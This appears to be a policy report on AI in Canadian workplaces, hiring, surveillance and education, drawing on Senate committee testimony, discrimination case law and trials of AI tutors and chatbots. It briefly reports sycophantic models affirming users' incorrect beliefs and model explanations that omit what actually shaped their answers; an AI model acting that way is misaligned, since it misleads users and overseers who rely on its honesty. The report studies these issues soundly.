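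Employers have legitimate reasons to monitor people, including safety and preventing theft. When 392 American restaurants installed software that flagged suspicious transactions, theft by servers fell by 22% and revenue rose by about 7%. For monitoring in general, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined results from 94 samples of workers in 2022 and found no overall improvement in performance and slightly more stress.

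The OECD reported in 2025 that 90% of the American firms it surveyed used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with 40% in Japan. It did not survey Canadian firms, and nobody seems to know how common such programs are in Canada.

### How hiring software discriminates without knowing race or sex

Software that learns from past decisions can repeat their flaws. Amazon trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of résumés, most of which came from men. The company abandoned the tool after its engineers noticed that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

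Deleting race and sex from the data does not eliminate bias, because other details can stand in for them. A postal code may reveal a lot about race, and a career gap is more common among women and people who have been ill. Katie Szilagyi told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights that systems designed to ignore race and sex had used other information in the résumé as a substitute.

Developers can also choose the wrong thing to predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted each patient's costs, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 18% to 47%.

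An employer could make the same mistake by using software to predict who will stay for two years. If Black employees used to leave early because managers treated them badly, the software may learn to score similar applicants lower. Its predictions might even be accurate, because managers may still treat Black employees badly.

Szilagyi also described a newer problem, which is that language models are more likely to select résumés they wrote. In a 2025 simulation of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Human rights law would not usually help someone who lost out this way, because an applicant's choice of chatbot is not a protected characteristic.

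### What audits of hiring models have found

Researchers usually audit a hiring model by giving it the same résumé several times and changing only a detail such as the applicant's name. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did this in 2024 with three language models, more than 500 résumés and 120 first names. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. They favoured men's names in 52% of tests and women's in 11%. These figures show how often the models had a preference, not how much that preference would reduce anyone's chance of a job.

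Jiafu An and colleagues measured that more directly in 2025, using about 361,000 invented résumés and five well-known models. The models scored women slightly higher than similar men, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. In another 2025 audit, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details about the employer, and the models favoured Black applicants and women, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

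The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and its instructions, and employers now use newer models than any of these. An employer therefore cannot rely on someone else's audit, or on its own audit from before the model was last updated.

Disabled applicants have received less attention. Kate Glazko and colleagues had GPT-4 compare a researcher's résumé with versions that added honours related to disability, such as a scholarship and a leadership award. The honours should have helped, but GPT-4 ranked the résumé with them first in only 15 of 60 trials. That rose to 37 after the researchers instructed it to avoid prejudice against disabled people.

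Philip Oreopoulos and Diane Dechief audited human recruiters in the same way, by sending invented résumés to employers in Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver. Résumés with English-sounding names got 35% more replies than résumés with Indian or Chinese names. A biased program can have a wider effect than a prejudiced manager at one company, because it can turn the same people away from every company that buys it.

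### A tool that passes 30% of men and 18% of women

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to be tellers at the bank in the Toronto mall. The bank's software has no data on their sex. It passes 33% of those with an unbroken work history and 3% of those with a career gap.

| | Men who applied | Men who passed | Women who applied | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 900 | 297 | 500 | 165 |
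| Career gap | 100 | 3 | 500 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 180 |

The software treats a man and a woman with the same history identically, but it passes 30% of the men and 18% of the women. If women had passed at the men's rate, 120 more women would have reached the next stage.

An auditor who only swapped men's names for women's would find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, she would have to add or remove the career gap, or compare the pass rates of men and women. David Lie proposes changing one word of an application to see what happens, but this is useful only if the tester knows which word to change.

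American regulators treat it as a warning sign when one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the best-performing group's. Here the women's rate is three-fifths of the men's. Canadian law sets no such threshold, so a tribunal would consider the size of the gap along with the other evidence.

A small employer may not have enough applicants to tell whether its software treats men and women equally. If 50 men and 50 women applied to the clothing shop and the software passed 15 men and nine women, the pass rates would be the same as at the bank. But a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five, even if the software treated both groups equally.

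### The rejected applicant's claim

One of the women the bank rejected had taken five years off to raise her children. To win a discrimination case, she has to show that she has a protected characteristic, that she suffered an adverse effect, and that the characteristic was a factor in that effect, though not necessarily the only one. The Supreme Court set out this test in 2012.

Her sex is a protected characteristic, and losing the chance of an interview is an adverse effect. The table would be strong evidence that the two are connected, because it shows that the rule about career gaps excludes far more women than men. To justify the rule, the bank would then have to show that it had adopted it in good faith for a purpose connected to the job, and that it could not accommodate people like her without undue hardship. If two days of training would bring a returning teller up to date, the bank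 would probably lose.

The Supreme Court developed the test for justification in 1999, in a similar case. British Columbia had dismissed Tawney Meiorin, a forest firefighter who did her job well, because she took 49 seconds too long to run 2.5 kilometres. About 35% of women passed the running test on their first attempt, compared with at least 65% of men. The province could not show that firefighters needed to run that fast, and Meiorin got her job back.

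But Meiorin knew that she had failed a running test, and by how much. The bank applicant may know only that she was rejected, and she normally has one year to complain. Even if she finds out that software ranked her, she doesn't have the pass rates, which the bank holds, or the code, which its supplier holds. Large banks already report to the federal government how many women they hire, but not how many women their software rejects.

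Bombardier, the aircraft maker, refused to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, because American authorities had denied him a security clearance without giving a reason. He won at Quebec's human rights tribunal, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against him because he had not proved that his origins were a factor in the American decision. General evidence about how the United States treated people from Muslim countries was not enough. An applicant rejected by software could lose a discrimination case for the same reason if the decision is never explained.

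The Court warned that a company could not blindly follow someone else's discriminatory decision. Secrecy makes it harder for the applicant to prove a connection, but if she succeeds, a bank that does not understand its own software would also find it hard to justify the result. Many cases would never get that far. Scassa expected trade secrets and the difficulty of proving causation to be serious obstacles in lawsuits over AI. She thought human rights commissions would need more money to investigate algorithms, and perhaps new legal powers.

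### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to estimate his risk of reoffending and other traits. Staff scored the tools from interviews and files, without AI. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, so Ewert argued they might not work for Indigenous prisoners. A high score can affect a prisoner's security level and chance of parole.

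In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour by seven votes to two. A federal statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to make sure the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without checking whether they worked equally well for Indigenous people. The majority held that this broke the statute.

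Ewert lost his Charter arguments. His equality claim required proof that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and nobody had done the research that could show this. He won under the statute because it made the prison service responsible for checking the tools. That win depended on a broad reading of one section, which the two dissenting judges thought dealt only with accurate record-keeping.

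The Court declared that the prison service had failed in its duty, but it did not find that the tools were biased and did not forbid the service to use them. The ruling came 18 years after Ewert first complained. He had known all along which tools the service was using and roughly how they worked.

The bank applicant could try a similar argument, because federal privacy law requires companies to keep personal information accurate enough for its purpose. But the Privacy Commissioner can only recommend changes, and it is unclear whether a court would apply the rule to the software's prediction as well as the facts on her résumé. A law requiring employers to test their software would avoid that dispute.

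### Whom the current rules leave out

Canada already has several rules written for automated decisions or electronic monitoring.

| Rule | Main requirement | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making | An impact assessment before a department uses a system | Private companies, Crown corporations and national security systems |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy law | Notice of a fully automated decision, with reasons on request | Decisions in which a person takes part |
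| Ontario's rule on job advertisements | A statement that the employer uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants | Employers with fewer than 25 staff, and federally regulated companies |
| Ontario's rule on electronic monitoring | A written policy on how and why the employer monitors staff | The same employers, and any limit on the monitoring itself |

Under the federal directive, officials answer a questionnaire about a system, its data and the people it affects, and the resulting score puts the system at one of four levels. Decisions may be fully automated at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The department must also test for bias and publish the assessment. The immigration department put its tool for sorting visitor visa applications at the second level. The tool can find that a simple application meets the eligibility rules, but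 only officers can refuse applications.

Departments score their own systems using a questionnaire, and the safeguards they report can lower a system's level. A system that scores 55% belongs on the third level, which requires a human decision. If the department reports enough safeguards, it can reduce the score by 15%, which moves the system to the second level and removes that requirement.

Quebec gives individuals more protection. Since September 2023, a company that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell that person. It must explain the main factors behind the decision if asked, and it must let the person present their case to an employee who can review the decision. The regulator can fine a company that fails to give notice up to $10 million or 2% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But an employer can avoid these duties by having a recruiter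 approve each ranking of applicants.

Quebec companies must also tell people before using technology that can identify, locate or profile them, and profiling includes analysing their performance at work. This requirement covers much of what employee-monitoring software does.

Ontario's rule on job advertisements took effect in January 2026. Senator Kristopher Wells told the April 20 hearing that he had just seen an advertisement saying "AI is not used to filter applications". The rule doesn't require employers to say anything when they don't use AI, so the advertisement suggests that some employers now see a benefit in saying so. Employers who do use AI don't have to explain what it looks for or whether anyone has tested it.

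In the Toronto mall, the clothing chain must therefore mention AI in its advertisement, but the bank does not have to. If Parliament passed Bill C-36 as it stands, only the bank applicant would have a right to an explanation, and she might not know to ask for one.

The law on workplace monitoring has similar gaps. Ontario has no privacy statute for most private-sector employees, so a shop could record every keystroke in its back office as long as it stated this in its policy. A union can challenge unreasonable surveillance before an arbitrator, but most of these workers have no union. The bank's employees have some protection because federal law allows a company to collect personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

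The Charter may also protect public employees. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that it protects teachers in Ontario's public schools. The case arose after a principal photographed two teachers' private online log, which was open on a classroom laptop.

### Consent and facial recognition

Privacy law relies heavily on consent, but Kristen Thomasen thought consent would increasingly fail to protect people. A company can draw conclusions about people who have given it no data, because they resemble people who have. Jennifer Pybus of York University, who has audited health and baby-tracking apps, said that reading the privacy policies could take up to three days, and that the data is then used for purposes nobody agreed to.

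Consent protects people even less at work, because someone who refuses may lose her job. Federal law already recognises this in an odd way, by letting a bank collect, without its employees' consent, the information it needs to manage them, as long as it tells them.

People in public places may not know they are being monitored, and so can't refuse. In 2020 Canadian privacy commissioners found that the mall owner Cadillac Fairview had put hidden cameras in information kiosks at 12 malls. Software used about five million images to guess shoppers' age and sex. The company said stickers on the doors had directed visitors to its privacy policy. The commissioners rejected that defence but had no power to fine the company.

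Thomasen wanted governments to ban systems that scan a crowd and identify the people in it. David Nolan of Amnesty International, who appeared before the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights on April 27, went further and asked for a ban on making or selling biometric technology that enables mass surveillance.

Thomasen's argument was partly about errors. She cited *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that classify faces by sex. The programs were wrong about up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Identifying people is a different task, but later American government tests found racial gaps in accuracy there too. Thomasen also mentioned police misidentifying Black people in Detroit, and concerns that Canadian immigration officials had relied on false matches, particularly in cases involving Black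 women. Szilagyi asked whether these systems were trained on Indigenous faces, since so many people in Manitoba's prisons are Indigenous.

Facial recognition has become much more accurate. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported 962 arrests and only ten false alerts, though eight of the ten involved Black people.

Thomasen also argued that scanning crowds, even without errors, destroys anonymity and could make people afraid to go out in public. A more accurate system makes this worse, because it can follow more people more reliably. The question for Parliament is whether catching several hundred more suspects a year justifies checking everyone who walks past a camera. In December 2025, the Edmonton police began testing body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people.

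A ban would need careful wording. Kwan cited the case of Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs it collected from the internet, as proof that courts will defend privacy. In 2025 an Alberta judge upheld the finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting the photographs, but also held that part of the province's consent law violated freedom of expression because it would restrict ordinary search engines too. A ban on identifying people in crowds would be easier to defend than a rule requiring consent for every use of a public photograph.

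### Notice, explanations, audits and human review

Telling people when software monitors or assesses them is the easiest remedy, and employers' own advisers favour it. *Productivity tracking* (Dobson, 2026) reported their advice that "the more transparency, the better". Notice helps the bank applicant decide whether to complain. It helps the insurance clerk much less, because she may know exactly how her employer tracks her and still have no way to challenge her score.

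According to EconoTimes' *Australian Institute Urges Legal Fairness Test for Workplace Surveillance*, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney want the law to require that workplace surveillance be fair, with complaints going to Australia's workplace tribunal. A similar rule in Canada could let a clerk judged on active minutes object that they are a poor measure of her job.

The European Parliament has asked for EU legislation that would guarantee human oversight of automated monitoring and decisions at work. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* describes rights for workers to request an explanation and a review, after which the employer might have to change or stop using the system. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* gives detailed examples of how online platforms could explain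 their decisions to workers.

An explanation is useful only if it is true. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues influenced language models' answers in ways that the models' explanations rarely mentioned. A hiring model's explanation could likewise sound sensible but have little to do with why an applicant was rejected. This supports Lie's preference for restricting systems that nobody can explain, although he told senators he was speculating about how to do it.

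But a system can be easy to explain and still discriminate, as the bank's one-sentence rule about career gaps does. A complicated model that passed men and women at similar rates would treat women better than that rule, even if nobody could say exactly how it worked. For hiring, it makes more sense to restrict software that an employer has not tested, or cannot test, than everything that is hard to explain. Explanations matter more when a decision depends on facts that the person affected could correct, such as whether a benefits claimant lives alone.

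Testing works best when someone other than the organization using the system is responsible for it. Nolan said companies and governments should not "mark their own homework" when deciding whether their systems are high-risk. He described Swedish fraud-detection software for benefits claims that disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. The authorities stopped using it after the country's privacy regulator investigated.

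Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit comparing how applicants do by sex and race. Researchers checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law also lets employers decide they are exempt if a person has enough influence over the result. State auditors later reviewed 32 companies that the city had checked and found at least 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

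A Canadian audit law would therefore need a wide definition and a regulator that looks for violations. It should also cover more than a comparison of pass rates. In 2024, the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the Law Commission of Ontario published a human rights impact assessment for AI that organisations can use to consider every protected characteristic and whether disabled people can get accommodation. Using it would reveal that a deaf applicant cannot follow a video interview, even if too few deaf people applied to produce a meaningful pass rate. The assessment is voluntary, so the employers who most need it may never use it.

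Legislators seem to prefer human review to other remedies, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In 2025 Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it up to 90% of the time. Reviewers might do better if they saw the applications before the software's ranking, but the employer would then save much less time than it had hoped.

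Companies that build or use these tools have reasonable objections to heavy rules. Shelby Austin asked the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights for rules that are proportionate to risk and target concrete harms such as fraud, because focusing on theoretical scenarios could stall innovation. A measured gap between men's and women's pass rates is a concrete harm, so her principle would support testing hiring software. Mohamad Yaghi said Farm Credit Canada had processes to reduce bias in its farming tools but admitted that some would remain, for instance where most of the data came from certain regions. A wrong crop suggestion is less serious than a lost job, and the farmer can ignore it.

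Hiring software can also have substantial benefits, which a ban on AI in hiring would prevent. In an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, economists had either a person or an AI voice agent interview each applicant, while human recruiters made every decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and about half as many reported sex discrimination.

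Small employers have the best case against a duty to test, since the clothing shop cannot learn much from 100 applicants. But if 200 similar shops use the same software, the supplier could combine results from 20,000 applicants and give every customer a reliable comparison. The shop would still have to check that it had not added its own rule about career gaps.

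## Whether AI should take the place of teachers, counsellors and mentors

Some of a school counsellor's most useful work is hard to measure. She might notice that a pupil has started eating lunch alone, before the pupil asks anyone for help. A school that replaces her with a chatbot therefore can't check the chatbot the way an employer can check hiring software, by comparing how many men and women pass.

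The Senate of Canada's summary lists "the replacement of trusted professionals" among the committee's concerns. But much of the testimony was about people who turn to AI because they can't see a professional.

### AI tutors in crowded classrooms

Senator Kristopher Wells, an educator, told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights on April 20 that a teacher with 40 to 45 students cannot get to all of them. A teacher who spent an entire one-hour lesson on individual help would have 80 seconds for each of 45 students. Wells suggested that an AI tutor could review the basics with some students and give harder work to others.

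David Lie agreed that AI could help where there are too few people, since it retrieves information quickly and is available at night. But he did not think it could replace people's ability to teach. Mark Daley said that five years ago only wealthy families could get a private tutor on any topic. He warned that software that can tutor students will also write their philosophy essays, so schools need to talk to students about what they want from an education.

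Lie's distinction between filling a gap and replacing a teacher is hard to apply to a school budget. If an AI tutor makes a class of 45 manageable, the school board has less reason to hire a second teacher. The students then miss out on the smaller class they might otherwise have had, even though no teacher has lost a job.

Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary.

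In Sierra Leone, teachers led students in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That would lift an average student above about 60% of those who did not use the tutor. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and the students who most needed help.

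Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khan Academy, an online practice site, with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, a trial covering 30 instructors at an American university, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. An average student with the tutor would score below about 64% of students without it.

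Supervision probably explains part of the difference. Teachers in Sierra Leone led the sessions, while students in Tennessee mostly did not use the tutor. A student who does not understand a maths lesson may not know what to ask.

Students can also use an AI tutor to avoid doing the work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised with an ordinary one did 48% better on the practice problems but then scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores but did not raise them. Something similar may have happened at the American university, but the lower grades there don't show how students used the tutor.

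An extra source of explanations also helps more where trained teachers and textbooks are scarce, so a crowded Canadian class with a qualified teacher would probably gain less than many classes in Sierra Leone. And eight weeks is too short to show whether students keep using a tutor once the novelty fades.

Schools could instead give the AI to teachers and tutors. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford ran a trial with 900 tutors, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested hints and questions. Students whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than other students, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors.

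### Chatbots as companions and counsellors

Tracy Luca-Huger, who runs Mentor Canada, told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights on May 4 that some young people now turn to chatbots for companionship and emotional support. She thought a chatbot could help someone rehearse an interview or a difficult conversation, but that replacing people with one could deepen a young person's isolation and delay them in seeking help.

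Katie Szilagyi warned that sycophantic systems are 40% more likely to affirm users' incorrect beliefs, especially when users express sadness. A good counsellor is warm but will sometimes tell a pupil that he is wrong. The 40% figure appears to come from an experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford, who retrained several models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals.

Chatbots can make people feel better for a while. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or joined a waiting list. After four weeks, depressed users' symptoms had fallen by about half, much more than those of depressed people on the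 waiting list, and the benefit remained a month later. But staff monitored Therabot's messages, and the trial did not compare it with a human therapist.

The evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness for long is much weaker. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran trials with more than 3,500 people and found that a month of regular conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological and social health, although some became attached to the AI. At the University of British Columbia, researchers asked about 300 first-year students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a supportive chatbot or write a short daily journal entry. After two weeks, the students who had texted a person were less lonely, while those who had texted the chatbot did no better than those who had kept a journal.

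In another four-week trial, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

These trials support Luca-Huger's view that chatbots are a poor substitute for friends, but they don't show that chatbots deepen isolation. Almost all the participants were adults, and a 13-year-old who is still learning how to make friends may respond differently. The question is urgent because 72% of American teenagers in a 2025 Common Sense Media survey said they had used an AI companion.

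Kristen Thomasen wanted the government to reject the suggestion that a chatbot can be a therapist or confidant. Therabot's results suggest that a specially built chatbot can do some of a therapist's work for some adults, but they don't justify selling a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist for teenagers.

Professionals also need help judging how chatbots affect the young people they work with. Senator Muggli told Evan Solomon that thousands of Canadian educators, mental health workers and police officers have trained to assess whether a young person may become violent. She asked what tools they would get to assess the risk from chatbots. Solomon talked about the AI Safety Institute, deepfakes and age limits, but named no such tool.

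### A national mentoring strategy

Luca-Huger asked the federal government to fund a national youth mentoring strategy that would expand programs, set standards and train mentors. She said the United States had invested more than $1 billion in youth mentoring, and that France and the United Kingdom also had national programs.

According to Mentor Canada's research, young people who had mentors were more likely to finish high school and report good mental health. This doesn't prove that mentoring caused the difference, because a confident teenager with well-connected parents may find a mentor more easily. Luca-Huger also said that 100,000 young apprentices had joined and that she believed only 34,000 had completed. If these are totals for the same year, they mostly count different people, since an apprenticeship takes several years.

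A German trial provides better evidence. Sven Resnjanskij and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group from 308 teenagers university students as mentors. After a year, mentoring had raised a combined measure of maths grades, patience, social skills and readiness for work by about half a standard deviation among the most disadvantaged. Part of the benefit came from having an adult to turn to for guidance, which supports Luca-Huger's argument for human connection. Luca-Huger recommended mentoring for young people of all backgrounds, but better-off teenagers in the trial gained nothing, so on this evidence Canada should start with the disadvantaged.

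Senator Marilou McPhedran asked where enough skilled mentors would come from. Luca-Huger answered that some could help briefly, for instance with a job application, while others would need more training. Brief help is easier to supply, but the German mentors met their teenagers regularly over many months, so their results are weak evidence for what a single conversation can do.

### People without a doctor or an adviser

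Jennifer Pybus told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights that largely unregulated AI systems are poised to displace regulated health workers. Her evidence also helps explain why people use AI. About 6.5 million Canadians have no family doctor. Citing the Menopause Foundation of Canada, she said that four in ten women see a doctor about their menopause symptoms, and that 70% of those women find the information unhelpful. On those figures, only 12 women in 100 get helpful information from a doctor. Women in her research described AI as polite and understanding, and some felt more in control of their health.

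Pybus warned that more than 20% of the health information from language models may be inaccurate or misleading. She also said that people who use generative AI for their health are five times more likely to experience harm. Some of these people may already have been sicker or had no doctor, so chatbots may not have caused all the harm.

A randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford avoids this problem. They gave nearly 1,300 British adults invented medical cases and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using those models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or another method of their choice. Some left out important details that a doctor would have asked about. Newer models may ask better questions, but a high score on a medical test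 doesn't mean that a patient at home will get the right answer.

Senator Martine Hébert objected that many regions have no workers for AI to replace and are just trying to keep services going. Lie suggested using AI alongside remote staff, so that people would still make the moral judgments. For example, a nurse could see patients by video while software checks her decisions. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without one.

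Places with few professionals may also lack the internet connections that online services need. Mohamad Yaghi told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights that broadband meets the national standard in 50% of First Nation reserve areas, compared with 93% of the rest of Canada. His organisation makes a desktop version of its farm software for this reason, but a video appointment cannot be replaced in the same way.

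### Whether age limits work

Lie proposed restricting young children's exposure to AI, or even banning it for the youngest, until researchers understand how it affects child development. He later described this as a pause in schools and online. Bill C-34 would set an age limit for social media but would regulate chatbots mainly through duties on the companies.

McPhedran doubted that lawmakers could enforce such limits, and pointed to Australia. Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. A company can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

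By mid-January the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many must have had several accounts or unused ones. The total doesn't show how many children stopped using social media. McPhedran said in April that well over half of children in the target age range were finding ways around the law. On May 4, Szilagyi told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights that more than 70% of young people could still access the ten banned platforms.

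Neither of them explained how researchers had counted. The law still lets children watch YouTube without an account, for instance. Still, the early figures suggest that a government can make companies close many accounts but cannot quickly keep most children off the platforms. A 14-year-old who gets back on with a false birth date may also lose the safety settings meant for teenagers.

Lie did not think a poor start made the policy a bad idea, and wanted governments to study and refine it. Suzie Dunn was more sceptical. She had spoken to rural teenagers who knew nobody nearby of the same race or sexual identity and had found a community only online. She preferred rules aimed at particular harms, and praised the gaming platform Roblox for moving towards letting children talk only to other children. Thomasen thought a platform too dangerous for children was probably unsafe for adults too. She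 compared age limits to regulating how drivers sit instead of making cars safe.

An age limit on companion chatbots might be easier to enforce than one on social media, because children who stop using a chatbot do not lose touch with friends. Character.AI, a large companion service, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. Keeping children away from all AI would be much harder. Dunn complained that people can barely opt out of it, because AI summaries appear even at the top of search results.

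Lie's pause is most realistic in schools, where education ministries and school boards choose the software. A province could keep chatbots out of kindergarten without checking anyone's identity. It would still have to allow some supervised trials, or researchers would know no more at the end of the pause than at the start.

### Rights to education and health care

Article 13 of the UN treaty recognises a right to education, but the Charter guarantees schooling only to English- and French-speaking minorities. Human rights statutes may be more useful to a student. In 2012 the Supreme Court set out its test for discrimination in the case of Jeffrey Moore, a dyslexic boy in North Vancouver whose school district had closed the centre that could have given him intensive help. The district said it had to save money, but the Court ruled that the district had discriminated, partly because it had not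 considered what else it could offer students like him.

A dyslexic student could rely on that ruling if a district replaced a reading specialist with an AI tutor. The district would need evidence that the tutor worked for students with dyslexia. An average gain across all students would not be enough, especially if the strongest students accounted for most of it.

The treaty also recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health, and the UN experts who monitor the treaty consider the quality of care as well as its availability. A chatbot is available at any hour, but its quality is less certain. The Charter contains no general right to health care, but in 1997 the Supreme Court held that British Columbia had to provide sign language interpreters where deaf patients needed them to communicate with doctors. A province that made patients use a chatbot before seeing a doctor would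 probably have to offer another route to people who could not use it because of a disability.

These rulings help much less when someone's town has never had a counsellor or a specialist, since governments have wide freedom to decide which services to fund. A chatbot may be the best help she can get, and banning it would leave her worse off. But the government could cite the chatbot as a reason not to hire anyone.

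Software can also shut people out of public services, a problem Evelyn Forget called "administrative exclusion". Audrey Tang told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights that people should know when AI affects their education or public services, and be able to challenge the result without needing a computer science degree.

Tang also wanted governments to be able to pause or retire an AI system without disrupting essential services. If a school has dismissed its counsellor and its chatbot turns out to be faulty, it must either keep the chatbot running or leave its pupils with nobody until it finds a replacement. A school that still has its counsellor can switch the chatbot off the same day.
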